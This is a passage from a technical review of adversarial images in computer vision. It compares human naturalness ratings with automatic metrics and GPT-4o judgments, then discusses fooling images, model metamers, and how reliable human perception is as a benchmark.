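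The verdict on AdvPP also depends on what it is compared with. In its designers' test, people who saw an edited picture beside its original picked out the edited one 69% to 75% of the time. The SCOOTER ratings can be converted roughly to the same scale. Across the whole study, ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 for altered images and 1.3 for real ones. If AdvPP's ratings vary as much and follow a bell curve, a random real photograph would outscore a random AdvPP image about 74% of the time. The two experiments therefore agree quite well on how visible the edits are. AdvPP's designers found their result encouraging because they compared it with cruder attacks, while the SCOOTER researchers compared AdvPP with real photographs and found that it failed.

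An average can also hide images that do look real. AdvPP's −0.52 could mean that every image looked slightly suspicious, or that people took half the images for ordinary photographs and found the other half as obvious as NCF's. Only the second case would show that an adversarial image can look natural, and the equivalence test doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Noticing an edit and naming the object

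SCOOTER's participants did not identify what the images showed, so its results do not measure whether people could recognize the content. One published example is a green lizard that NCF tinted an unnatural red. Most people would rate it −2 but would presumably still call it a lizard.

The experiment also did not check whether people would give the altered images their original labels, as the SCOOTER definition requires. They probably would for the colour attacks, but this is less certain for ACA. The researchers describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Some of ACA's 1,270 successes may be images that people could not label, or cases of label drift.

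### Image metrics against people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so most papers on attacks report automatic scores instead. Fazlija and colleagues computed several of these scores for their six attacks. One was the Fréchet distance between each attack's images and the real photographs, using features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. A lower distance is supposed to mean a more realistic set of images.

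The Fréchet distance ranked the six attacks in exactly the reverse order of people's average ratings. NCF, which people rated lowest, had the best score by far, and AdvPP had the worst. When the researchers combined eight automatic scores into one ranking, NCF again came first. They take this as a warning against relying on such metrics.

However, the comparison is flawed because the image sets differ in size. The researchers used every image that each attack produced, which was 241 for AdvPP and about 2,735 for NCF. The error from small samples is roughly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images, so if only set size mattered, multiplying each distance by $N$ would give about the same result for every attack. The table lists the attacks by how natural people judged them to be, starting with the most natural.

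| Attack | Images | Fréchet distance | Distance × images | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 449,000 | 0.049 |
| SemanticAdv | 422 | 1,329 | 561,000 | 0.041 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 1,007,000 | 0.235 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 933,000 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 501,000 | 0.074 |
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 402,000 | 0.067 |

The raw distances of AdvPP, SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF differ by a factor of nearly 13, but by a factor of only 1.4 after multiplication. Set size could therefore account for most of NCF's apparent advantage over AdvPP.

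The statistical error is probably only part of the effect. The 2,966 originals include at most a few photographs from each of ImageNet's classes, so a set of 241 images leaves out most classes. Even the unaltered originals of those 241 images would be some distance from the full collection. By contrast, NCF's set includes altered versions of 92% of the originals.

The kernel distance, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, avoids the statistical error. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares it with the Fréchet distance on the same medical images. When the sets shrank from 600 images to 50, the Fréchet distance rose by a median of 29%, while the kernel distance did not change. On Fazlija and colleagues' attacks, the kernel distance ranks SemanticAdv and AdvPP first, as people do, but rates the garish cAdv and NCF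 as much closer to real photographs than ACA and DiffAttack. The multiplied figures also single out ACA and DiffAttack. DINOv2 features seem to respond strongly to pictures redrawn by a diffusion model and weakly to absurd colours.

A common but incomplete remedy is to compare sets of equal size, as *HistoFID* (2026) does for microscope images of tissue.

The same bias probably explains why all four Fréchet distances in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* lie below their own 95% confidence intervals. The paper compares generated road-sign damage with real damage, and one of its distances is 25.46, with an interval of 26.27 to 27.89. Such intervals come from resampling the images with repeats, so each new sample contains fewer distinct images, which tends to push the distance up.

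Metrics that score one image at a time do not depend on the size of the set. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such metrics that compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ, a neural network trained to judge image quality, did best overall. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings of images made with the SemanticAdv attack, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

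The metrics agreed poorly with people partly because the human ratings were noisy. Participants gave about 3,050 ratings to 1,839 of NCF's images, fewer than two per image, and no metric can closely match averages that noisy. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and the correlation between TOPIQ's scores and people's ratings was still only 0.10.

Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch for attacks on cars. They had 126 people rate the naturalness of 2,688 simulated street scenes, with at least ten ratings per scene. SSIM, a standard formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings. The correlation was only 0.11 for LPIPS, which compares features computed by a neural network. On 504 photographs of real scenes, LPIPS had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to give better scores to images that people found less natural.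 The researchers suspect that adversarial patterns, which are designed to disturb neural networks, also corrupt the features these metrics use.

They also trained their own metric on the human ratings. It reached 0.75 on simulated scenes but only 0.43 on the real photographs, so even a metric made for this purpose loses much of its accuracy on a new kind of picture.

### Models as judges

Vision-language models can answer the same question as the human participants. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions based on the participants' instructions and had it rate each image separately. Rating the 2,966 photographs with GPT-4o costs about $5, while a human study of one attack costs $293.

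| Images | People's average | GPT-4o's average | Correctly judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 96% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |

GPT-4o's ranking of the attacks was much closer to people's than the Fréchet distance's ranking was. GPT-4o was more confident than people about real photographs, and it caught the obvious colour changes. It was weak on the subtle attacks, where a judge is most needed. It leaned towards "real" for AdvPP's images, while people leaned towards "modified".

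Comparing a method's average rating with the average for real photographs avoids some of this error. GPT-4o's average for AdvPP was 1.3 points below its average for real photographs, a larger gap than the 1.1 points in the human study. A researcher who looked only at the sign of the rating, instead of comparing the two averages, would conclude that AdvPP's images pass as real.

*ImagenWorld* (2026) found the same kind of gap when it compared a vision-language model with people in rating generated images. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on whether a picture fits its description and looks good. But it was too lenient about visible defects, such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects, and these are the flaws that show people an image has been altered.

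Careful questioning can make a model's answers more reliable. *VLIC* (2025) has a model describe the flaws in two compressed copies of an image before deciding which copy is closer to the original. The researchers then swap the copies and ask again, so that any bias toward the first or second picture cancels out. The SCOOTER test used neither safeguard with GPT-4o, which gave a single number and no reasons.

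### Worn traffic signs

The result of the human study in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* was much more favourable to the attacker. The attack adds rust, dirt, cracks and faded paint to pictures of traffic signs, using a generator trained on photographs of damaged signs. It searches for a pattern of damage that causes a classifier to misclassify the sign. Against eight ordinary networks, its average success rate was 91% on one dataset and 93% on another.

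The 32 participants rated ten groups of pictures for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. Each group contained a real sign and altered versions from three attacks:

| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| Adversarial wear | 3.66 |
| Laser beam across the sign | 2.17 |
| Shadow across the sign | 1.66 |

The worn signs scored far above the other attacks and 0.51 points below real signs. The researchers describe this as closely matching real signs, but their Friedman test doesn't support that claim. It checks whether all four kinds of picture received the same ratings. The p-value of about $10^{-15}$ shows that at least one kind differed from the others, and the low ratings for lasers and shadows would be enough to produce that result. The researchers did not test whether worn and real signs were equivalent. Both this study and SCOOTER used five-step scales, and a gap of 0.51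 would be too large under SCOOTER's equivalence margin of 0.2.

Even so, the gap is less than half of AdvPP's, and the attack fooled its targets far more often than AdvPP did.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference probably comes from the question participants were asked. A convincing rust stain looks realistic even if somebody added it with a computer, so a participant who rates realism has no reason to mark it down. SCOOTER's participants were looking for edits and had just practised finding them. The worn signs may also have looked more realistic because they appeared in the same groups as signs crossed by laser beams, while SCOOTER's altered images were compared only with real photographs.

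The question put to judges cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Li and colleagues also asked about naturalness on a five-point scale and got a much worse result for the attacks. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93 and cars with the most natural of five attacks averaged 2.77, a gap of 1.16. Those attacks covered cars in patterns that few people have seen on a car, whereas most people have seen a rusty road sign. An attack seems more likely to look natural if it imitates a change that viewers already expect in that kind of object. SCOOTER's attacks had to work on photographs from nearly a thousand classes, and no single kind of damage would look natural on all of them.

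Naturalness ratings can also vary with the viewing conditions within one study. Li and colleagues found that the choice of lighting, distance and camera angle could raise naturalness by up to 35%. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack across all scenes combined, but AdvCam looked more natural from some angles and at a distance of ten metres. An experiment with a single viewpoint could therefore have ranked either attack first.

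The raters also differed between studies. The 32 people who rated traffic signs were all between 23 and 35, and 17 of them had a background in computer vision. Experts might spot generated damage more easily than others, which would make the favourable result more impressive. However, the traffic sign study used only ten groups of pictures, which is few compared with the thousands in SCOOTER.

The networks under attack also differed. The traffic-sign classifiers had no special protection, while SCOOTER's network had been trained to ignore small changes. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible flaws appear when an attack has to fool a robust network reliably. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that cAdv and NCF produced more conspicuous colours in their experiment than in the samples from the original papers. They suggest that the original authors may have chosen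 flattering samples, or that the attacks had to make larger changes to fool the robust network.

SCOOTER tested whether its results were specific to the robust network by running the altered images through four ordinary classifiers. For each attack, it compared how natural an image looked with how many of the four classifiers it fooled, and found correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. It concludes that the choice of network does not explain its findings. But all the images had been made to fool the robust network, so they already contained the changes needed to do so. The same six attacks might need much fainter changes to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, and SCOOTER's participants never saw images made that way.

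## Out-of-distribution images that models recognise and people do not

People can presumably still name NCF's red lizard, but other adversarial images show no object they can name. These images look like static, stripes or scattered dots, yet a model labels them with near certainty. They are the main reason not to say that out-of-distribution adversarial images look natural in general, although researchers disagree about how meaningless they are to people.

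### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images of this kind with an evolutionary algorithm and called them fooling images. The algorithm keeps one champion image for each label. At each step it copies a champion, changes the copy at random and runs the network on it. If the network's confidence in some label is higher for the new image than for that label's champion, the new image replaces the champion.

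The researchers stored the images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel has its own number, which starts out random, so the results look like television static. In the indirect version, a small network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One change to the network alters many pixels together, which produces stripes, rings and repeated shapes.

In fewer than 50 generations, the search found static images that LeNet, the digit classifier, labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in the static images across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

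Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognisable pictures because visitors to the website Picbreeder had used the same indirect method to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could name. But on Picbreeder, people chose which pictures survived. When selection depended only on the network's confidence, evolution kept whatever features separated one class from the others, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange against blue for "starfish". Someone who knows the label can often see why the network gave it. Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not guess the label unaided, but they did not test this.

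"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" attributes these errors to the fact that a classifier only learns to tell classes apart. The region of pixel space it labels "starfish" can therefore extend far beyond any photograph of a starfish, as later measurements of perceptual manifolds also suggest. The paper proposes that a model that also estimates how probable an image is could discount confident labels for unrecognisable images. That might not work for simple patterns, since generative models often rate simple pictures as more likely than real photographs.

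Newer networks also give confident labels to images that people do not recognise. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts with a black canvas and changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, keeping the change only if it raises the network's confidence in a chosen label. With 50,000 tries per label, median confidence reached 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The images differed from the black canvas in only 1.25% and 3.62% of their pixels, respectively.

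Adding fooling images to the training data as an extra class has had mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues did this for AlexNet, its median confidence in new patterned images made to fool it fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But LeNet was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of their networks, and SPOOF still produced images with median confidences above 97% when they tripled the number of tries.

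The latest version of the attack works on OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which turn a picture into an embedding rather than a class label. An embedding is a list of numbers that other software can compare with the embeddings of captions or other pictures. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) edited white canvases to match each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For OpenCLIP, edits to an average of 0.29% of the colour values, or about 440 out of 150,528, made 94.1% of the canvases match the description of the intended class better than any other description. On average, the canvases matched it better than real photographs of the class did. For DINOv3, which uses no text, 85.8% of the canvases came closest to the average embedding of photographs of the intended class.

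Neither SPOOF nor SPOOK includes a test on people, but there is little to recognise in a white canvas with a few hundred coloured specks. Other models mostly fail to recognise the intended class too. DINOv3 assigned it to only 0.6% of the canvases made for OpenCLIP, and mild JPEG compression stopped OpenCLIP itself from recognising it in many of them.

The older patterned images transferred better between networks. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. Some of those patterns evidently contain something that different networks respond to, and people might respond to it too.

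### Can people read them?

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this in eight experiments on five sets of adversarial images. In most of them, participants read that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and they had to guess its answers. The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images. Each appeared with two labels, the machine's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images, and people picked the machine's label 74% of the time. They preferred it for 45 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone point out that the other three come closest to the ideal of an adversarial example, because people actively rejected the machine's answer.

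A random label can be easy to rule out, since someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. The second experiment therefore had people choose between the machine's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". In the third, they chose from all 48 labels, and in a variant they answered the question "What is this?" In the fourth, they saw eight images of static and chose the one that matched a given label.

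Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
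| Patterned image, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned image, guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned image, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Label, choose among eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing gets one right on average, so a person who got two right counted as agreeing with the machine. So did half of those who got exactly one right. About 45% of people guessing at random would therefore count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

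### Guessing from a list

Agreement well above chance still needs an explanation. People might recognise some of the objects, or they might use a colour or a curve to rule out some of the labels. The number of labels helps to separate these possibilities, because someone who sees a dog in a photograph will say "dog" whether the list has two entries or 48. Suppose people recognise a share $k$ of the images and guess blindly on the rest. With $n$ labels, their expected score is

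$$k+\frac{1-k}{n}.$$

A score of 74.2% with two labels then gives a $k$ of about 48%. For the same images with 48 labels, a score of 10.1% gives a $k$ of about 8%. A longer list should not reduce recognition this much, but it would make guesses less likely to succeed. A person who could rule out 38 of the 48 labels and picked blindly among the remaining ten would score 10%.

Dujmović and colleagues tested the same idea by varying the wrong answers for ten of the 48 patterned images. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, where chance was 25%. Another 100 chose between the network's label and three that shared some visible feature with the image, and their agreement was only 28.5%. For an image with a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano, the other choices were "lighter", "missile"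 and "table lamp". The researchers picked these labels by eye to make the task hard, but no such choice would stop people from recognising an ordinary photograph of a volcano. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels with all 1,000 available.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which image they saw. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the class. When the alternatives were random wrong labels, people agreed with the network well above chance on the images that looked most like the class and below chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

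Some kinds of fooling image seem completely unreadable to people. People performed at chance on the static evolved to fool LeNet. Dujmović and colleagues then made new static to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked people which of three images matched a class. Agreement with the networks was at chance overall, and was not significantly above chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone's participants had done better with static, perhaps because, as Zhou and Firestone noted, many of their images show a faint object near the middle when viewed closely.

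Zhou and Firestone concede that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images in the ordinary sense. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, which looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* one. A classifier's output cannot show that difference because it has to be a label from a fixed list, and they argue that people who choose from a list are doing the same thing. This is a fair defence of their comparison between people and machines, but it does not make the images recognisable, because people see the resemblance only after someone has supplied the answer.

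The few fooling images that people can read are adversarial only if people clearly see something other than the network's label. One of the 48, which the network labelled a chain-link fence, does look like a chain-link fence, so the network made no mistake and the image is not adversarial. Dujmović and colleagues found that people agreed with one another more than with the networks, but their answers still varied a great deal.

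### Model metamers

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes images made to match a network's internal response to a particular photograph, whereas fooling images match a label. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces responses matching those to a given photograph from some stage of the network onwards.

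To make one, the researchers run a photograph through the network and record the activations $A$, the numbers that the network computes at the chosen stage. They then start with random noise and adjust its pixels over 24,000 steps so that its own activations $A'$ come closer to $A$, minimising

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}.$$

Every later stage works only from these activations, so if they match, all later activations and the final label match too. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images.

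People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair", so chance accuracy was about 6%. They classified about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly in an earlier laboratory version of the test, and at least as many in the online version. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Accuracy fell with each later stage and was close to chance for the last stages of all ten standard networks. Many of those last-stage images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern. The networks still recognised these metamers as accurately as they recognised the photographs.

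The pattern was much the same for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still harder than real photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, resistance to attacks did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were. A network's accuracy on out-of-distribution pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, also had no significant correlation with how recognisable its metamers were.

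Other networks usually could not recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers either, and the ones they could recognise tended to be the ones people could. Many of a network's invariances therefore seem to be specific to that network. If so, an image matched to several networks at once should look more natural to people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-stage metamers matched to several convolutional networks can look natural and recognisable.

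Images that fool several networks in the same way can still be unrecognisable to people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. A fooling image only has to produce one label, while an ensemble metamer has to reproduce thousands of activations from a real photograph. This probably explains much of why people recognise ensemble metamers more easily.

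All these experiments find images that a network treats as equivalent and then test whether people do too. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead alters a photograph little by little in directions taken from a network's features, and uses people's answers to find the point where they notice the change. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones, so a picture's early features can change somewhat while it still looks the same to people.

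### Photographs that dissolve

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts with a legible photograph and destroys it while the network's answer stays correct. The conditions are the reverse of those for a norm-bounded example:

$$\|x'-x\|_2>\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y.$$

Borji's attack must change a photograph by more than $\varepsilon$, measured as straight-line distance between pixel values, without changing the network's correct label $y$. At each of 60 steps, the attack moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in that label. If the result is still too close to the original, the attack moves it further away. The photographs turn into coloured noise, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had earlier turned one digit into another without changing a network's answer.

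The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The attacked network is a ResNet-18, and VGG-11 is another classifier that was not used in the attack. The noise columns are a control in which Borji added random noise of exactly the same size to each photograph.

| Distance from the original | ResNet-18, attack | VGG-11, attack | VGG-11, noise | People, attack | People, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
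| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

The 100% column is partly a result of selection, because Borji kept only images that the network labelled correctly before and after the attack, but the attack hardly ever failed. Borji uses VGG-11 as a stand-in for people, but it is a poor one. At the greatest distance, VGG-11 was right on 48.5% of the images, while people could read almost nothing and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

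The human figures come from a pilot with five people. The 8% is one correct answer out of 12, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 25%. The fall from 88% to nearly zero is too large to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to support finer comparisons.

VGG-11 was far more accurate on attacked images than on images with noise of the same size, and Borji takes this as evidence that the structure of a change matters and not just its size. The five people did about equally badly on both. VGG-11 may simply be bad at classifying noisy images, since at a distance of 2.5 it got 54% of them right while people got 81%. Borji also tested CLIP, which was more accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on noisy ones (66% against 17% at a distance of 8) but less accurate on attacked ImageNet images than on noisy ones (33% against 61% at a distance of 100).

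Simple arithmetic makes a better case that size alone does not determine legibility. The 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph average about 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Halving the brightness of a typical photograph therefore moves it a distance of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{3072\times(0.47^2+0.25^2)}\approx 15.$$

Most people would easily recognise a frog in a darkened photograph, but people recognised 9% of Borji's attacked images at a distance of only 12.

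### What the detectors flagged

Out-of-distribution detectors try to measure how far an image is from the training data, which is different from how far it is from the original photograph. Borji tested several on the attacked CIFAR-10 images, setting the main ones to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary photographs. One detector looks for low confidence, and another computes an "energy" score from the network's scores for all the labels. Neither flagged any of the images, which is unsurprising because the attack makes the network more confident. A detector that compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training set also missed them all.

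The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images. It measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the training classes, relative to how much those features normally vary. But it already flagged every image at a distance of 1, where people got 88% right, about the same as for untouched photographs. By this measure, those images were well outside the training distribution even though people could still recognise them.

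The detector can also make the opposite error and pass images that people probably could not recognise. Borji added a small penalty to the attack to keep the features close to normal. At a distance of about 12, detection fell from 100% to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Nobody showed these images to people, but they had changed as much as images that people could hardly ever recognise. Late-stage metamers should also evade any detector that uses only the matched features, because those features have nearly the same values as in a real photograph.

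A detector's verdict or a large distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether people can recognise an image. It matters more whether the change preserves the shapes that people use to identify things. Darkening a photograph keeps every outline in place. In Borji's images, the texture no longer resembled the original's at all by a distance of 5, while the outlines broke up more gradually as people's accuracy fell. An attack that rewards only a model's confidence does not directly reward keeping or creating outlines. On Picbreeder, where people chose which images survived, the kind of program that produced Nguyen and colleagues' meaningless patterns also produced pictures that people could name.

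## How reliable human perception is as the standard

Experiments on adversarial images usually count people's answers as correct. But people also misread distorted pictures, and their answers depend on how long they look and what they know. If their answers vary a lot for these reasons, "natural to humans" describes several standards, and the same image can meet some of them but not others.

### People and models on distorted photographs

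Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) helped establish the usual way of comparing people with networks on images unlike the training data in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They distorted photographs, for instance by adding noise or lowering the contrast, and had people and networks sort them into 16 everyday categories. The data cover twelve kinds of distortion and about 83,000 human answers, according to *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026). People did far better than the best networks of the time.

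Distortions such as blur and noise are a weaker test for models trained on pictures from the web, because the web already contains images like that. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched about 400 million web images and easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. They then designed six distortions that should be rare even online. One replaces each tile of a photograph with another picture of a similar colour, and another scatters small patches of other photographs over the image. The new images were further from web pictures, with a Fréchet distance of about 70, compared with about 40 for the older distortions, measured using the features of a CLIP model.

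Nineteen university students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Guessing would score about 6%. The table gives average accuracy over five strengths of each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Broken into vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
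| Digital glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Covered with patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, and the average person 47.0%. Li and colleagues also report 55.2% for the "best human observer", but this figure combines the top scores of different people, because each student saw only two of the distortions and about six people saw each one. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person. None of the models is newer than 2024, so models had already overtaken people on this kind of test by then, except on a few distortions where the best person was still slightly ahead.

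People scored low even though the pictures contained enough information to identify most of the objects. When the researchers trained one of the models further on the same distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. They suspect that models often identify the object from its background. At the strongest setting, the shapes and patches hide more than 90% of the object, but a strip of water may be enough for a model to label the picture "boat".

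The correct labels in this test come from the undistorted photographs, so a person who cannot recognize a boat in the distorted version is marked wrong. If human perception is the standard, a picture that nobody can recognize has no correct label. The models' advantage on such pictures therefore has little to do with whether adversarial images can look natural.

People did much better in an experiment with milder conditions. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs from ten very different classes. Six people labelled 25 images at each of four opacities, the highest about 50%, with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every opacity, while the best models in the comparison were about 87% accurate at the highest.

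The shapes in *LAION-C* hid at least 62% of the object on average, and viewers had only 2.5 seconds to look. The two results are therefore compatible. People can see through a faint pattern if they have time, but they are poor at reconstructing a mostly hidden object. The result from Zimmerli and colleagues is weaker evidence that people still beat models in general. They compared people with only five models and left out the largest version of DINOv2, which was the most robust of the 36 models in the rest of the study. Their human figures are also based on only 150 answers per opacity.

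On other visual tasks, people and recent models perform similarly. Multimodal models now describe scenes about as well as people, according to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), even for pictures that older models described badly. In *DistortBench* (2026), people and models had to identify which of four kinds of distortion an image contained. The average person was right 60.2% of the time and the best model 61.9%, while a majority vote among people reached 65.7%. So a person may correctly sense that a picture has been altered but be unable to say how.

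Models that match people's accuracy still make different mistakes. Caglar and colleagues looked at one-way confusions, such as calling cats dogs more often than dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, compared with 54% for networks. But the networks' imbalances were more than three times as large, and the networks tended to put distorted images into the same few categories. An accurate model is therefore a risky substitute for a human panel, since the two may disagree on the images an attacker would look for.

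### A scale based on human difficulty

People do not have a training set that researchers can inspect, so it is unclear what "out-of-distribution" would mean for a person. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to measure how much harder a distortion makes images for people. They start by converting each person's accuracy $a$ into a logit, $l=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The score for a distortion is then

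$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}}-\bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}},$$

where $\bar{l}$ is the average logit and $s$ is the standard deviation of people's logits on undistorted images.

Suppose people average about 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs, which is a logit of 2.94, and the standard deviation of the logit is 0.5. A blur that lowers accuracy to 80%, a logit of 1.39, scores about −3.1. If lowering the contrast also reduces accuracy to 80%, it gets the same score, although the two distortions look nothing alike. A stronger blur that lowers accuracy to 50% scores about −5.9.

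Xu and colleagues used this to score 65 combinations of distortion and strength from the line of work that Geirhos and colleagues began. The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than chance on the extreme group, and the researchers recommend leaving those images out of comparisons between people and models because there is no consistent human answer to match.

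This scale distinguishes two distances that the term "out-of-distribution" conflates, one from a model's training data and one from the reference group for people. The snowy street would be out-of-distribution for a network trained on summer photographs but in the reference group for people. A heavily blurred photograph could be extreme for people but in-distribution for a model trained on many blurred pictures.

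The scale measures legibility, not realism, so pictures like the tree recoloured blue would probably score near zero. It also applies only to whole sets of images and is based on just four people per condition. Seven of the 65 conditions did not differ significantly from undistorted photographs, but a test with so few people could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Small changes that influence people

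Human perception would be an unreliable standard if the changes that fool networks also fooled people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with attacks designed to fool ten networks at once. They added a layer to the networks to imitate human vision, which is sharp only near the centre of gaze. The attacks changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is visible on a screen but normally leaves the object recognisable.

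The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". For comparison, the researchers also showed unaltered pictures and pictures with the adversarial change added upside down, which disturbs the picture just as much but hardly affects networks.

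Some people took part with more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 sets of results. In 69 of these, people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, and in 61 they were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the upside-down controls. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment and say that people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher on the attacked pictures than on the controls.

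In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an airplane that the researchers had altered to make networks answer "dog", and then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the networks' answer more often than they would have by chance. The attack therefore pushed people towards a particular wrong answer, rather than only making the pictures harder to see.

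Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes affect people who can look for as long as they like. They showed participants two copies of the same photograph side by side, each with a different faint alteration. For example, one copy of a picture of an omelette might be altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. Participants had to choose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

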